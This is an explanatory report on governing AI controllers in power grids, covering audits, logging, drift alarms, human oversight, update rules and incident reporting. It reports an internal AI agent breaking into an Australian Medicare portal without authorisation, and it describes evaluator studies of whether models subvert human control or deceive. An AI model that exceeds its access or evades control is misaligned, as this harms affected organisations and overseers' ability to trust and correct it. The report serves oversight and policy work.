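State audit offices have experience auditing algorithms in public administration. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine algorithms used by Dutch government bodies and found that only three met all its basic requirements. The other six exposed the government to risks including bias, data leaks, unauthorised access and poor control over performance.

The court looked at responsibilities, the model and its data, privacy, general IT controls and ethics. An algorithm could therefore fail the audit because too many people could change it, even if its answers were accurate. The same test would be useful for the feeder, where anyone who can change the filter's settings could raise its limit from 1.05 to 1.10.

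In 2024 the court surveyed 70 government organisations, which reported 433 AI systems in total. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems in use, and for about a third they did not know whether the system was performing as expected. The survey relied on their own answers, so the actual situation may be worse.

An auditor could apply these methods fairly easily to a benefits agency that used the language-model caseworker. A state audit office usually cannot audit a privately owned grid company, but it could audit the public regulator that oversees the company and check whether the regulator knows which controllers the company uses.

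### The upstream model

An auditor with full access to the grid company usually still cannot inspect the upstream model. The company and its provider can send documents to the model and study its answers, but they normally cannot see its training data or parameters. A regulator's powers over the grid company may not extend to an AI company two contracts away.

If the grid company can download a model and run it on its own computers, its engineers can freeze the version and repeat a test exactly, though the training data will often still be secret. With a rented model, the company would have to negotiate with the provider for a fixed version.

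In late 2026, two of the main suppliers began to admit outside assessors. Anthropic announced employee-like access for METR in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) and argued that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate. The six assessors have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*. Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto their conclusions, as Boero (2026) noted in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

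The redactions can be extensive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still report its main conclusions and explain where redactions affected them. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models itself. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgement more than usual, although they can see where they are doing so.

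OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. On 16 November it named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Two of them have described their terms in some detail:

| | Apollo Research | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Four months, with six staff | Six weeks from early December |
| Subject | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether anyone could detect it | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour |
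| Limits on publication | OpenAI may request redactions; findings from staff conversations need its confirmation or independent proof | OpenAI may request redactions; no results on models used only inside the company |
| Right to describe the limits | Yes | Yes |

The details come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research's statements quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides on any request for more access. An unredacted report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

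Critics consider these limits serious. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reports that by 4 December, Apollo Research was describing its access as too narrow for a credible embedded assessment.

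None of the published work covers infrastructure. METR's assessment at Anthropic concerned the speed of AI research, and OpenAI said its first assessments would focus on "alignment and safeguards for models during training and internal use". Mowshowitz also quotes a plan for METR to examine OpenAI's largest RL run, but that run trains OpenAI's own model and does not involve voltage control. An auditor of the feeder could use the assessors' findings as background on whether a model tends to deceive people, but would still have to test the model on maintenance notes to find out whether it confuses times such as 10:00 and 12:00.

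## Monitoring, human intervention and model updates after approval

An audit covers one version of the feeder's controller under the conditions at the time. After approval, customers install new equipment, suppliers release new software, and the staff who watch the controller get used to it. The grid company has to notice these changes early enough to act, which requires good records of what the controller did.

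### The record of one decision

At 13:00 in the earlier example, the safety filter changed the policy's proposal from 20 kilovars to 40. An engineer who wanted to reconstruct that decision months later would need these records:

| What to record | Entry for 13:00 |
|---|---|
| Inputs | Every meter reading with its time, including 1.046 at the end of the line; inverters absorbing 60 kilovars |
| Instructions | The morning's documents, the full prompt and the language model's exact answer |
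| Versions | Language model, prompt, RL policy, safety filter and the filter's model of the feeder |
| Proposed action | Absorb 20 kilovars |
| Safety-filter result | Predicted voltage 1.054; action changed to 40 kilovars |
| Final command | 40 kilovars, with the inverters' confirmation |
| Human response | No alarm and no intervention |
| Outcome | 1.050 at 13:05 |

The company has to store the language model's answer because the model may not produce the same one again. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the US and Australian government cybersecurity agencies, point out in guidance from December 2025 that developers usually build some randomness into these models. The agencies also want logs to identify the AI separately from staff and ordinary machines. Otherwise an investigator might not be able to tell whether the controller or an engineer sent the 40-kilovar command.

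The log can include the language model's written reasoning, but an investigator should treat it only as a lead to check, because it does not always accurately describe how the model reached its answer.

Storing these records costs too little to justify deleting them. At two kilobytes per decision, a year of decisions made every five minutes takes up about 210 megabytes. Inaccurate clocks are more likely to cause problems. If a meter's clock runs five minutes slow, an investigator may attribute a voltage reading to the wrong command.

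A benefits agency would need a similar record for the language-model caseworker of the documents it processed, its draft, the official's changes and the time the official spent on the file. The time matters because an official who approves a 40-page medical file in 20 seconds has probably not read it.

### Noticing drift

Drift is a loss of accuracy over time as conditions move away from those in the training data. A new bus charging depot or more solar panels on the feeder could cause it. The policy does not change, so inspecting the software would not reveal the problem.

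The company can get the earliest warning by comparing each day's loads and solar output with the range in the policy's training data, though many differences will be harmless. It can also compare the voltage the filter predicted with the voltage the meters show five minutes later. If the filter keeps predicting 1.050 and the meters keep showing 1.053, the filter's model of the feeder is probably out of date, and it may be passing commands that it should block.

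A rising number of filter corrections is another sign. Statistical process control, a method from factory quality control, can set the threshold for an alarm on that number. CISA and ASD's ACSC use it in their example of how to monitor a maintenance tool. Suppose the filter normally corrects 6 of the feeder's 288 decisions a day. If the corrections were independent, the daily count would have a standard deviation of about 2.4. An alarm set three standard deviations above normal would go off at 14 corrections, which would happen by chance about once a year.

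This alarm is slow to find small changes. If corrections rose permanently to 8 a day, it would take about a month on average to go off. A running total works faster:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − 7)

Here xₜ is the number of corrections on day t, and 7 is the normal 6 plus an allowance of 1. In normal conditions the total falls back towards zero. At 8 corrections a day it grows by about 1 a day, so an alarm set at 15 would go off after roughly two weeks. Real corrections bunch together on sunny afternoons, so the company should use its own records to set these limits. It should also investigate if daily corrections suddenly drop to zero, because the filter may have stopped working.

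The language model writes only one record a day, too few to show drift quickly, so the company could run the auditor's test documents through it every week. If the answers become noticeably different when the model is supposed to be unchanged, the supplier may have altered it without telling the company.

### Returning to conventional control

CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend setting thresholds in advance for a return to non-AI control, such as a fall in performance or safety below a stated level. They leave the numbers to the operator. Reasonable triggers for the feeder might be:

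| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| An independent meter shows an illegal voltage | Immediate return to conventional control |
| Fewer than 18 of 20 meters report | Immediate return |
| The filter finds no acceptable command | Immediate return |
| A software version differs from the approved one | Immediate return |
| The morning's record is missing or fails its checks | The RL controller continues with standard goals that engineers wrote in advance |
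| A drift alarm goes off | An engineer investigates that day and switches to conventional control if the cause remains unclear |

Under conventional control, each inverter can follow a fixed curve that sets its reactive power from the voltage it measures locally. The inverter should store this curve and switch to it if no command arrives for, say, ten minutes. Without that rule, a broken communications link could leave a midday command in force all evening. The inverters should also change over gradually, since switching all at once could disturb the voltage.

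An engineer should decide when the controller may resume. If it resumed automatically as soon as the readings looked normal, the same fault could switch it on and off repeatedly.

Returning to conventional control is fairly easy on the feeder because the older method needs little attention. On a railway, a dispatcher who takes over from a failed program during a major disruption has to manage the hardest traffic of the day, perhaps after months without practice. A benefits agency that switches off its AI caseworker needs enough trained officials to decide the claims, and it will not have them if it has already cut those jobs.

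### How much time a person has

A person can prevent harm only if there is enough time to see the problem, understand it and act:

time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time until harm

Suppose an engineer notices an alarm after 30 seconds, takes three minutes to understand it and needs another minute to switch the inverters to conventional control. If the clouds clear and the voltage passes its limit two minutes after the alarm, the engineer will be too late to prevent it.

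| Time between decision and effect | Examples | Approve | Interrupt | Review afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds | Microgrid frequency; traffic lights | Only the limits, in advance | Only later commands | Yes |
| Minutes | Feeder voltages; rerouting a late train | If decisions are few and clear | If the alarm comes early enough | Yes |
| Hours or days | The feeder's morning record; a benefits claim | Yes | Yes | Yes |

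The number of decisions also limits human review. At one minute each, approving the feeder's 288 daily commands would take 4.8 hours. An engineer responsible for 100 feeders would receive a new command every three seconds on average. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe a better opportunity for human review in air traffic, where staff can plan the distribution of flights up to seven days ahead and have ample time to examine automated recommendations.

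*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) distinguishes four modes of human oversight. All four could apply to the feeder at once, for different decisions.

| Mode | Person's role | Use that the authors propose | Possible use on the feeder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human out of the loop | No routine role; the system has fixed limits and a fallback | Balancing a grid within milliseconds | RL controller at night, with nobody watching |
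| Human on the loop | Watches and can take control | Steady operation; predictive maintenance | RL controller by day |
| Human in the loop | Must approve before the system acts | Restoring service; other high-consequence decisions | The language model's morning record |
| Human in command | Sets goals, limits and rules for escalation | Crises and disaster recovery | The voltage limit and the rules for returning to conventional control |

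If the person does nothing, a system with a human on the loop carries on, while one with a human in the loop waits. Inattention can therefore let a bad command through in the first case and causes delay in the second. Delay is usually safer when the decision is to refuse someone benefits, but not when a grid needs power rerouted within minutes.

Sharma and Pursiainen's paper is conceptual and contains no experiments, so it does not show that people perform these roles well. They put humans in command during crises while acknowledging that stress and too much information make human judgement worse. These positions are compatible if people make the main choices beforehand. For example, engineers can decide before a storm which customers must keep their supply, leaving fewer difficult choices to make during it.

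### How well people supervise automation

Controlled experiments give good reason to doubt that a human supervisor will catch most errors. In a 1993 study by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, people supervised an automated monitor while doing other tasks in a flight simulation. They detected about 33 per cent of the monitor's failures when its reliability was constant and about 82 per cent when it varied. A controller that works well every day may therefore be harder to supervise than one whose reliability varies.

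In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick compared people who did a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid. When the aid did not flag an event, people using it missed the event about 41 per cent of the time, compared with about 3 per cent for people with the same instruments but no aid. Users also often followed the aid's advice when their other instruments showed it was wrong. In a 2014 analysis of 18 experiments, Linda Onnasch and colleagues found that more automation generally improved routine performance but made people worse at coping when it failed.

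People can also intervene when they should not. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey reported in 2015 that people were less willing to rely on a statistical model after watching it make forecasts, including some errors, even when they had seen it outperform a human forecaster. An engineer who has seen the controller make one bad decision might switch it off for a month, even though the conventional settings would do worse.

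None of these experiments tested professional grid engineers with a combined system, so the percentages may not apply to the feeder. But people have tended to trust reliable automation too much in enough settings that a grid company should assume its own staff will do the same until tests show otherwise.

Frequent false alarms make supervision harder still. Suppose one decision in 10,000 is dangerous, and an alarm catches nearly all of these but also goes off for 1 per cent of harmless decisions. Across 100 feeders, staff would see about 290 alarms a day, about three of which would be for dangerous decisions. For this reason, CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to compare false alarms with the rate of real problems.

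Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe GridOptions, which they call the first AI-based decision-support tool in a transmission operator's control room. It shows the evidence for and against several possible actions, so the human operator has to compare them and cannot simply click "accept". This screen design should reduce both excessive trust in the tool and excessive suspicion of it.

The grid company can also measure how well its engineers catch errors. About once a week, it could plant a false morning record, such as one with the hospital's ceiling at the wrong hours, and remove it before it reaches the RL controller. If the engineers caught only 30 of 50 planted errors in a year, the company would learn, before a real error got through, that their approval was a weak safeguard.

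### What is advice and what binds

CISA and ASD's ACSC wrote the guidance *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* with the US National Security Agency, the FBI and government cybersecurity bodies from Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Operational technology means the computers that monitor or control physical equipment. The law firm Pillsbury gives the guidance's release date as 3 December 2025.

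The agencies' four principles are that operators should understand AI's particular risks, consider whether a use needs AI at all, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and ways to fail safely. The agencies say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for operational technology, because the models can be unreliable and invent facts. They also recommend limiting AI's active control of equipment when no human is in the loop.

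The feeder's design does not fit this advice well. Its language model does not command the inverters, but it writes the hospital's voltage ceiling, which is close to a safety decision. The design would be closer to the guidance if an engineer approved the morning record, or if a rule let the language model tighten an engineer's standard limits but never relax them.

The agencies also prefer systems that send data out of the control network without giving outside software lasting access to the network. This suits a tool that only gives advice, but the feeder's morning record must be sent back into the network, so the company would need an entry point that accepts only a valid record in the fixed format.

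The document states that it creates no legal requirements, but a grid company can make parts of it binding on a supplier by contract. The agencies suggest contract terms requiring suppliers to disclose the AI in their products, report signs that it may act wrongly and let the operator switch AI features off. According to Pillsbury, the principles leave open how to divide liability and put the governance into practice.

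The EU AI Act does bind, but its duties on logs, oversight and use for high-risk infrastructure systems start only on 2 December 2027. They fall on both companies:

- **Logs.** The provider must design the system to record events automatically throughout its life (Article 12). The provider and the deployer must each keep the logs under their control for a suitable period of at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise (Articles 19 and 26).
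- **Human oversight.** The provider must design the system so that people can understand its limits, watch for excessive trust in it, override it and stop it safely (Article 14). The deployer must assign people with the necessary competence, training and authority (Article 26).
- **Monitoring.** The deployer must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If it has reason to think that use may present a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the market surveillance authority (Article 26). The provider must collect and analyse data on performance throughout the system's life (Article 72).

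Keeping logs for six months is too short for the feeder. An engineer who investigates the summer's high voltages the following January might find that the company has already deleted June's records. The Act also does not list the fields that an infrastructure log must contain, so a provider could record the final command but not the policy's original proposal. The grid company should ask for the full record in its contract.

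Sharma and Pursiainen point out that the oversight duty does not ban fully automated operation. A provider could comply without having a person approve every voltage command, but a stop button alone would be weak oversight if nobody could realistically press it in time.

The European Union's July 2026 amendment dropped the intended compulsory template for providers' monitoring plans. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties begin. Providers that want to test their monitoring through a full summer before then will have to start without this guidance.

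### Two updates to the feeder

Suppose the supplier of the upstream model replaces it with a newer version in September. The new model makes fewer mistakes on the test documents, but it sets more cautious voltage ceilings, often 1.02 where the old one set 1.03. The RL policy was trained on few ceilings that low. It starts to use almost all the inverters' spare capacity by late morning, and the filter's corrections increase.

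In November the provider retrains the policy on the past year's data, which now include the bus depot and the lower ceilings. The new policy handles both better on average. But the data include only a few days with the capacitor bank out of service, and the new policy does slightly worse on those.

A careful company would repeat the auditor's whole-system tests after each change, then introduce the new version on a few feeders before the rest. Rules may require it to review the changes, depending on where the controller operates and how the provider described its plans.

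### The updates under NERC's change standard

CIP-010 is NERC's security standard for changes to computer systems on the bulk grid. It covers systems in the high- and medium-impact tiers and generally excludes local distribution, so it would not apply to either update on the feeder. It could apply if a transmission company used the same design on a medium-impact system.

The current version, CIP-010-4, requires the company to keep a baseline that lists each system's operating system or firmware, commercial and open-source software, custom software, open network ports and security patches. NERC's *Technical Rationale and Justification for Reliability Standard CIP-010-4* (2020) explains that a change to any item triggers the process. The company must authorise and document the change, identify the cybersecurity controls it could affect, check them afterwards and update the baseline within 30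 days. For high-impact systems, it must also test the change beforehand where technically feasible.

Installing a new language model on the transmission company's own covered computers would normally trigger this process, because the software version changes. But if the supplier runs the model on its own servers, an update may not change the company's baseline and could therefore escape review.

The retrained policy is harder to classify because it may be only a new file of numbers that the same program loads. Under NERC's explanation, custom software may include locally written scripts. This supports treating the file as custom software, but the explanation does not mention learned parameters. It is safer to list the policy's version in the baseline and treat every retraining as a change.

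The final draft of the next version, NERC's *CIP-010-5* (2024), instead requires the company to authorise a change if it alters the behaviour of cybersecurity controls such as network access, malware protection or logins. A retrained policy that does not affect these controls would probably need no authorisation under the standard. When installing new software on a covered system, the company would still have to check the software's source and integrity if the supplier makes this possible.

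FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026), a final rule issued in March, approved CIP-010-5, a standard adapted to systems whose software moves between machines. The standard's start date is unclear. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026) gives 1 April 2028, but the formula it quotes, the first quarter to begin at least 24 months after 26 May 2026, points to 1 July 2028. Companies that notify their regional body can adopt the standard early, from late November 2026, six months after the rule took effect.

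Both versions protect systems against tampering and weak security, but neither covers whether an update makes the system's decisions better or worse. A policy that proposed dangerous voltages could therefore pass every check if the ports and passwords still worked.

### The updates under the AI Act

If the feeder's controller is high-risk, Article 43(4) of the AI Act, as adopted (European Union, 2024), requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

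Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that continue to learn in use. Changes to such a system and its performance do not count as substantial if the provider determined them at the time of the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The European Union's *Recital 128* (2024), part of the Act's preamble, describes continued learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out".

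The feeder's policy stays fixed until engineers retrain it, so the exception may not cover the November update. The provider has a better argument under the general definition, because it can plan periodic retraining in the first assessment. A convincing plan would specify the kind of data, the training method, the tests and the worst acceptable results, including on days with the capacitor bank out of service, because a promise to "retrain on new data" gives very little information about the result. The November policy would need a new assessment if its weakness on those days fell outside the plan and affected the accuracy or robustness that the Act requires.

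The September update is harder to plan for because the provider cannot describe in advance a model that another company has not yet built. The provider could instead plan a procedure, such as accepting a new model only if it passes a test on 3,000 documents and keeps its ceilings within the range on which the policy trained. The more cautious ceilings would have failed the second condition. Whether planning a procedure is enough remains unsettled. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) treats a vendor's replacement of an underlying model as a case that depends on what the first assessment anticipated. In June 2026 the Commission's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on the subject. CERRE is a European think tank, and the paper's series had support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft.

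CERRE also observes that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define the first assessment. This choice is especially important for infrastructure because the provider carries out the assessment itself. A broad plan could let the provider make years of updates without another assessment, and no outsider would have to agree that the plan was reasonable. If the grid company makes a substantial modification on its own, it becomes the provider and has to do the new assessment.

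A planned change to one AI system can still cause problems in another that relies on it. CERRE gives the example of a hospital where one system scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses the scores to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. The first system's supplier recalibrates it under a plan declared in advance, and its accuracy for elderly patients improves. The alarm system may then perform worse, although it has not changed, because the same score now indicates a different level of risk than it did when the alarm system's supplier tested it.

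The feeder's language model and RL policy have the same relationship. If the provider assessed them as one system, it has to consider how the lower ceilings affect the policy. If two companies supplied them as separate systems, each could correctly report that its own product had not been substantially modified. Article 72 requires providers to monitor interactions with other AI systems where relevant, but it does not make any company responsible for testing the combination before the update goes live. Only the grid company sees both products at work, so its contracts should give it advance notice of every update and the right to keep the old version until it has tested the two together.

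## Reporting and investigating failures

Even a grid company that tests every update will sometimes have an outage and have to work out whom to tell. Suppose the company uses a system that combines a language model and an RL policy to reroute power between feeders by opening and closing switches. A repair crew has one of two parallel cables out of service until 15:00, but the language model writes 13:00 in the morning's record. At 13:10 the RL policy's inputs show both cables as available, and it proposes moving a district onto that route. The safety filter takes its network map from the same record, so it passes the proposal, and an engineer approves it after 20 seconds. The remaining cable overloads, a relay disconnects it, and 12,000 customers lose power for three hours.

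### The AI Act's two-day limit

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it happened. The provider normally has 15 days after becoming aware of the incident, but only 10 if someone has died and 2 for a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure.

The reporting duty in Article 73 of the Act applies to infrastructure systems in Annex III from 2 December 2027, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank. The amended *Article 113* postpones the high-risk classification but not Article 73. The reporting rule therefore seems to have been in force since August 2026 without covering any infrastructure systems.

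The example outage would not trigger the two-day limit even after that date, because the company can restore the supply. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) treats a disruption as irreversible if, for example, it contaminates water or soil, or disables a substation that would take years to replace. By that standard, even a national blackout might not count as irreversible if power returned the next day. A provider that cannot yet tell whether the damage is permanent should send an initial report.

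The draft exempts most infrastructure failures from the AI Act's reporting rule. Its rationale is that two other EU laws already require infrastructure companies to report disruptions. Failures of AI used in electricity, water, gas, heating, road traffic and digital infrastructure therefore have to be reported under the AI Act only if they breach fundamental rights. One of the draft's examples is a load-shedding system that uses a proxy for household income and systematically cuts power to poor areas. An RL policy could learn such a pattern if its reward did not account for who loses supply. An outage caused by an overloaded cable that affected rich and poor alike would not have to be reported under the Act.

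This reading is open to challenge. Article 73(9) gives the exemption to providers that are themselves subject to equivalent reporting duties. A grid company that built its own controller would probably meet that condition, but a software company that sold it the controller might not. The draft is also inconsistent, because under an earlier passage a severe disruption reported under network-security law also counts as a serious incident under the AI Act if AI caused it and it is irreversible. The Commission appears not to have adopted a final version by early December 2026, so it can still correct this. It should, because the market surveillance authority is well placed to notice that the same product has failed at three companies. It can do that only if someone reports the failures to it.

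Where the AI Act's duty applies, under the draft the deployer should inform the provider within 24 hours, and take over the reporting if the provider does not answer within 24 hours. The provider must investigate, but it must tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect the search for causes. The draft's examples of such changes include updating software, overwriting training data and modifying log files. A provider that wanted to retrain the switching policy overnight would have to notify the authorities first, and would be wise to save the failed version. The rule does not bind the upstream supplier in the same way, so the supplier could change the language model during the investigation unless the contract prevents it.

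### Reports about the outage itself

The EU's network-security directive, NIS2, requires companies in sectors such as energy, transport and water to report incidents that have caused, or could cause, severe disruption to their services. It covers accidents as well as attacks, but it defines an incident as an event that compromises data, or services that depend on "network and information systems". A company could argue that no incident occurred because its computers worked normally and carried out a bad but authorised command. The Critical Entities Resilience Directive fits the example better because it covers significant disruptions of essential services whatever their cause. National thresholds would largely determine whether a three-hour power cut affecting 12,000 customers counts as significant.

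In the United States, grid companies report large disturbances to the Department of Energy on Form DOE-417 and to NERC under its standard EOP-004. The thresholds depend on the size of the disturbance, whatever technology caused it. If each of the 12,000 customers in the example were using 3 kilowatts, the outage would amount to 36 megawatts, which is too small for either report because the usual thresholds are 200 or 300 megawatts. A state commission may require its own outage report.

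The US cyber-incident reporting rule is not yet in force. CISA missed an October 2025 deadline to complete it, and *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reported on 10 November that the rule had been under White House review since 1 October. For now, only federal civilian agencies must report to CISA. *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, notes that the final text is not public and that companies have raised concerns about the rule's scope and triggers.

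The underlying statute concerns events that endanger information or computer systems "without lawful authority". It probably wouldn't cover a mistake by the company's own controller, but it might cover an attacker's false maintenance note. When the 72 hours begin, the company may not know which of these happened.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
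| AI Act, Article 73 (infrastructure: from December 2027) | Serious incident involving high-risk AI; under the draft, only rights breaches for infrastructure | 2, 10 or 15 days | Market surveillance authority | No routine publication |
| NIS2 | Severe disruption, actual or possible | 24 hours; 72 hours; final report a month later | National cyber-response team or authority | Only what authorities decide to release |
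| Critical Entities Resilience Directive | Significant disruption of an essential service, actual or possible | 24 hours | National authority | Only what authorities decide to release |
| DOE-417 | For example, 50,000 customers without power for an hour, or an uncontrolled loss of 300 megawatts for 15 minutes | 6 hours for the first; 1 hour for the second | Department of Energy | Short summaries of events; detailed accounts stay confidential |
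| NERC EOP-004 | For example, loss of 200 or 300 megawatts for 15 minutes, depending on the company's size | 24 hours or the end of the next working day, whichever is later | NERC and others named in the company's plan | No routine publication |
| US cyber-incident rule (pending) | Qualifying cyber incident; ransom payment | 72 hours; 24 hours | CISA | Reports exempt from freedom-of-information requests |

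Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* points out that a single cyber incident at an American utility can require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition. Staff may have to write these reports while still restoring power.

### Failures that nobody has to report

If the engineer had noticed the error and rejected the switching plan, no customer would have lost power. The AI Act would not require a report, because its definition of a serious incident requires actual harm. The two EU directives cover some events that could have caused serious disruption, and NIS2 lets companies report other near misses voluntarily. An American company would normally not have to report anything. Yet the language model would have made the same mistake as in the outage, and knowing about it would be just as useful to other companies that use the model.

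Aviation has a good way of collecting reports of near misses. In the United States, pilots and air-traffic controllers can send confidential reports to NASA, which removes the names before sharing the lessons. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days. A similar scheme for AI controllers could also automatically collect cases where a safety filter corrected the controller's action, since people may not have noticed these near misses.

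Thresholds based on size can also hide a common cause. If one faulty update cut power to 12,000 customers at each of 50 American companies, 600,000 customers would lose power, but no company would reach the threshold of 50,000 customers, and each might attribute its outage to a fault in its own cables.

A slow loss of efficiency is even less likely to produce a report. Suppose a retrained voltage controller raises energy losses by half a percentage point on 1,000 feeders that each deliver 20,000 megawatt-hours a year. The extra loss would be 100,000 megawatt-hours a year, or $5 million at $50 per megawatt-hour. Customers might pay for it through their bills for years, even though every voltage stayed within legal limits and nobody lost power. A regulator could find the loss by requesting the figures and comparing similar feeders with and without the controller.

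### The Medicare breach

An organisation may not know that it has suffered an incident. On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Services Australia runs the portal but had not deployed the agent, which was an internal OpenAI system without the usual safeguards of the company's public models.

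Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from documents released to parliament:

| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff find the email | 84 |
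| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials have been informed | 92 |

The agent retrieved both public and non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence of access to patient records or personal information. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that three other government systems may have been affected.

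A 72-hour deadline that started when OpenAI documented the breach would have brought the notice forward by almost four weeks, to 15 August. It would not have shortened the first 54 days, because such deadlines normally start when a company becomes aware of an incident. A developer that reviews its agents' activity only every few months could meet the deadline and still leave a victim exposed for that long. Notification rules therefore also need to require developers to monitor their agents promptly.

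Most of the reporting rules above would also put the duty on the wrong organisation. They generally require the organisation whose service is disrupted to report, but Services Australia could not report a breach it had not noticed. Article 55 of the EU AI Act partly addresses this. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". It is unclear whether this covers an agent used only inside the company, and the provider would report to the AI Office, not directly to the victim. A better rule would also require the provider to notify the affected organisation directly, through a contact that someone checks at all hours, since OpenAI's email waited almost 36 hours in the public inbox.

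### Who investigates

After a failure is reported, another body investigates the cause. It may aim to punish someone, prevent a recurrence or explain what physically happened, and its aim affects what people will tell it.

| Investigator | Main purpose | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator with power to punish | Enforce rules | Can demand records and order changes | Companies may say as little as possible |
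| Independent transport-safety board | Find causes and prevent a repetition | Can criticise companies and regulators | Recommendations are usually not binding |
| Expert panel | Explain a complex technical failure | Members know the system in detail | Some may work for organisations under examination |

FERC and NERC investigated a human switching error that resembles the example. On 8 September 2011, a technician in Arizona missed a step while switching equipment at a substation. A major line disconnected, and within 11 minutes about 2.7 million customers in Arizona, California and Mexico had lost power. FERC and NERC found that grid companies had also planned poorly and could not see enough of one another's networks. Enforcement cases against several companies followed. A company that expects such a case has good reason to have its lawyers check every answer it gives investigators.

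The US National Transportation Safety Board cannot fine anyone, and federal law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages. Companies involved in an accident provide technical staff to help establish the facts, but the board writes the conclusions. Great Britain plans similar inspectors for driverless vehicles. Electricity networks generally have no permanent equivalent, so regulators, government inquiries or temporary panels investigate major blackouts.

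### The Iberian blackout

The inquiry into the blackout of 28 April 2025 in mainland Spain and Portugal is the best recent guide to how such a panel works. The association of European transmission operators (ENTSO-E, 2026) attributes the blackout to a combination of factors, including oscillations, weak control of voltage and reactive power, and cascading disconnections of power stations. None of the causes it lists involves AI.

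EU law required the investigation. The panel had 49 members from grid companies, regional coordination centres and energy regulators. Experts from unaffected grid companies in Austria and Hungary led it, and experts from the Spanish and Portuguese grid companies were also members. This membership gave the panel detailed knowledge of the networks but made it less independent than a transport-safety board. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) states that the panel did not intend to assign liability, which it left to national authorities.

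In the blackout on 28 April 2025, the first major loss of generation came at 12:32:57, and within 24 seconds, by 12:33:21, the last alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected. The investigating panel first met on 12 May 2025, published the facts on 3 October and published its final report on 20 March 2026, 326 days after the blackout. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* lists 16 meetings during the investigation.

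Missing data made the Iberian blackout harder to investigate. According to Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout new expert panel report reveals the*, the panel still lacked some information from Spanish companies when it wrote its factual report. Some gaps were permanent. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal on 28 April* (2026) quotes the panel as saying that the owners of certain generating units had no fault recordings, so it could not identify why those units disconnected before the blackout. Some clocks were not synchronised accurately enough to establish the order of events, and the transmission operators could not fully observe parts of the grid. Digital Substation adds that the grid had too few synchronised sensors to reconstruct the earlier oscillations fully.

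The panel's evidence that household-scale solar units disconnected was also weak, because it came from a single inverter company. An investigator of the switching outage could face the same problem if the local inverters came from five manufacturers and only one kept records. The grid company's decision log would record the commands the company sent, but not necessarily how each inverter responded.

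The panel also examined what people could realistically have done. At 12:32, about 58 per cent of the capacity of Spain's shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power and lower the voltage, was connected. Staff had to connect the rest by hand and did not have enough time. An inquiry limited to whether staff had the right equipment would have missed the lack of time.

### Assigning cause when software and people both contributed

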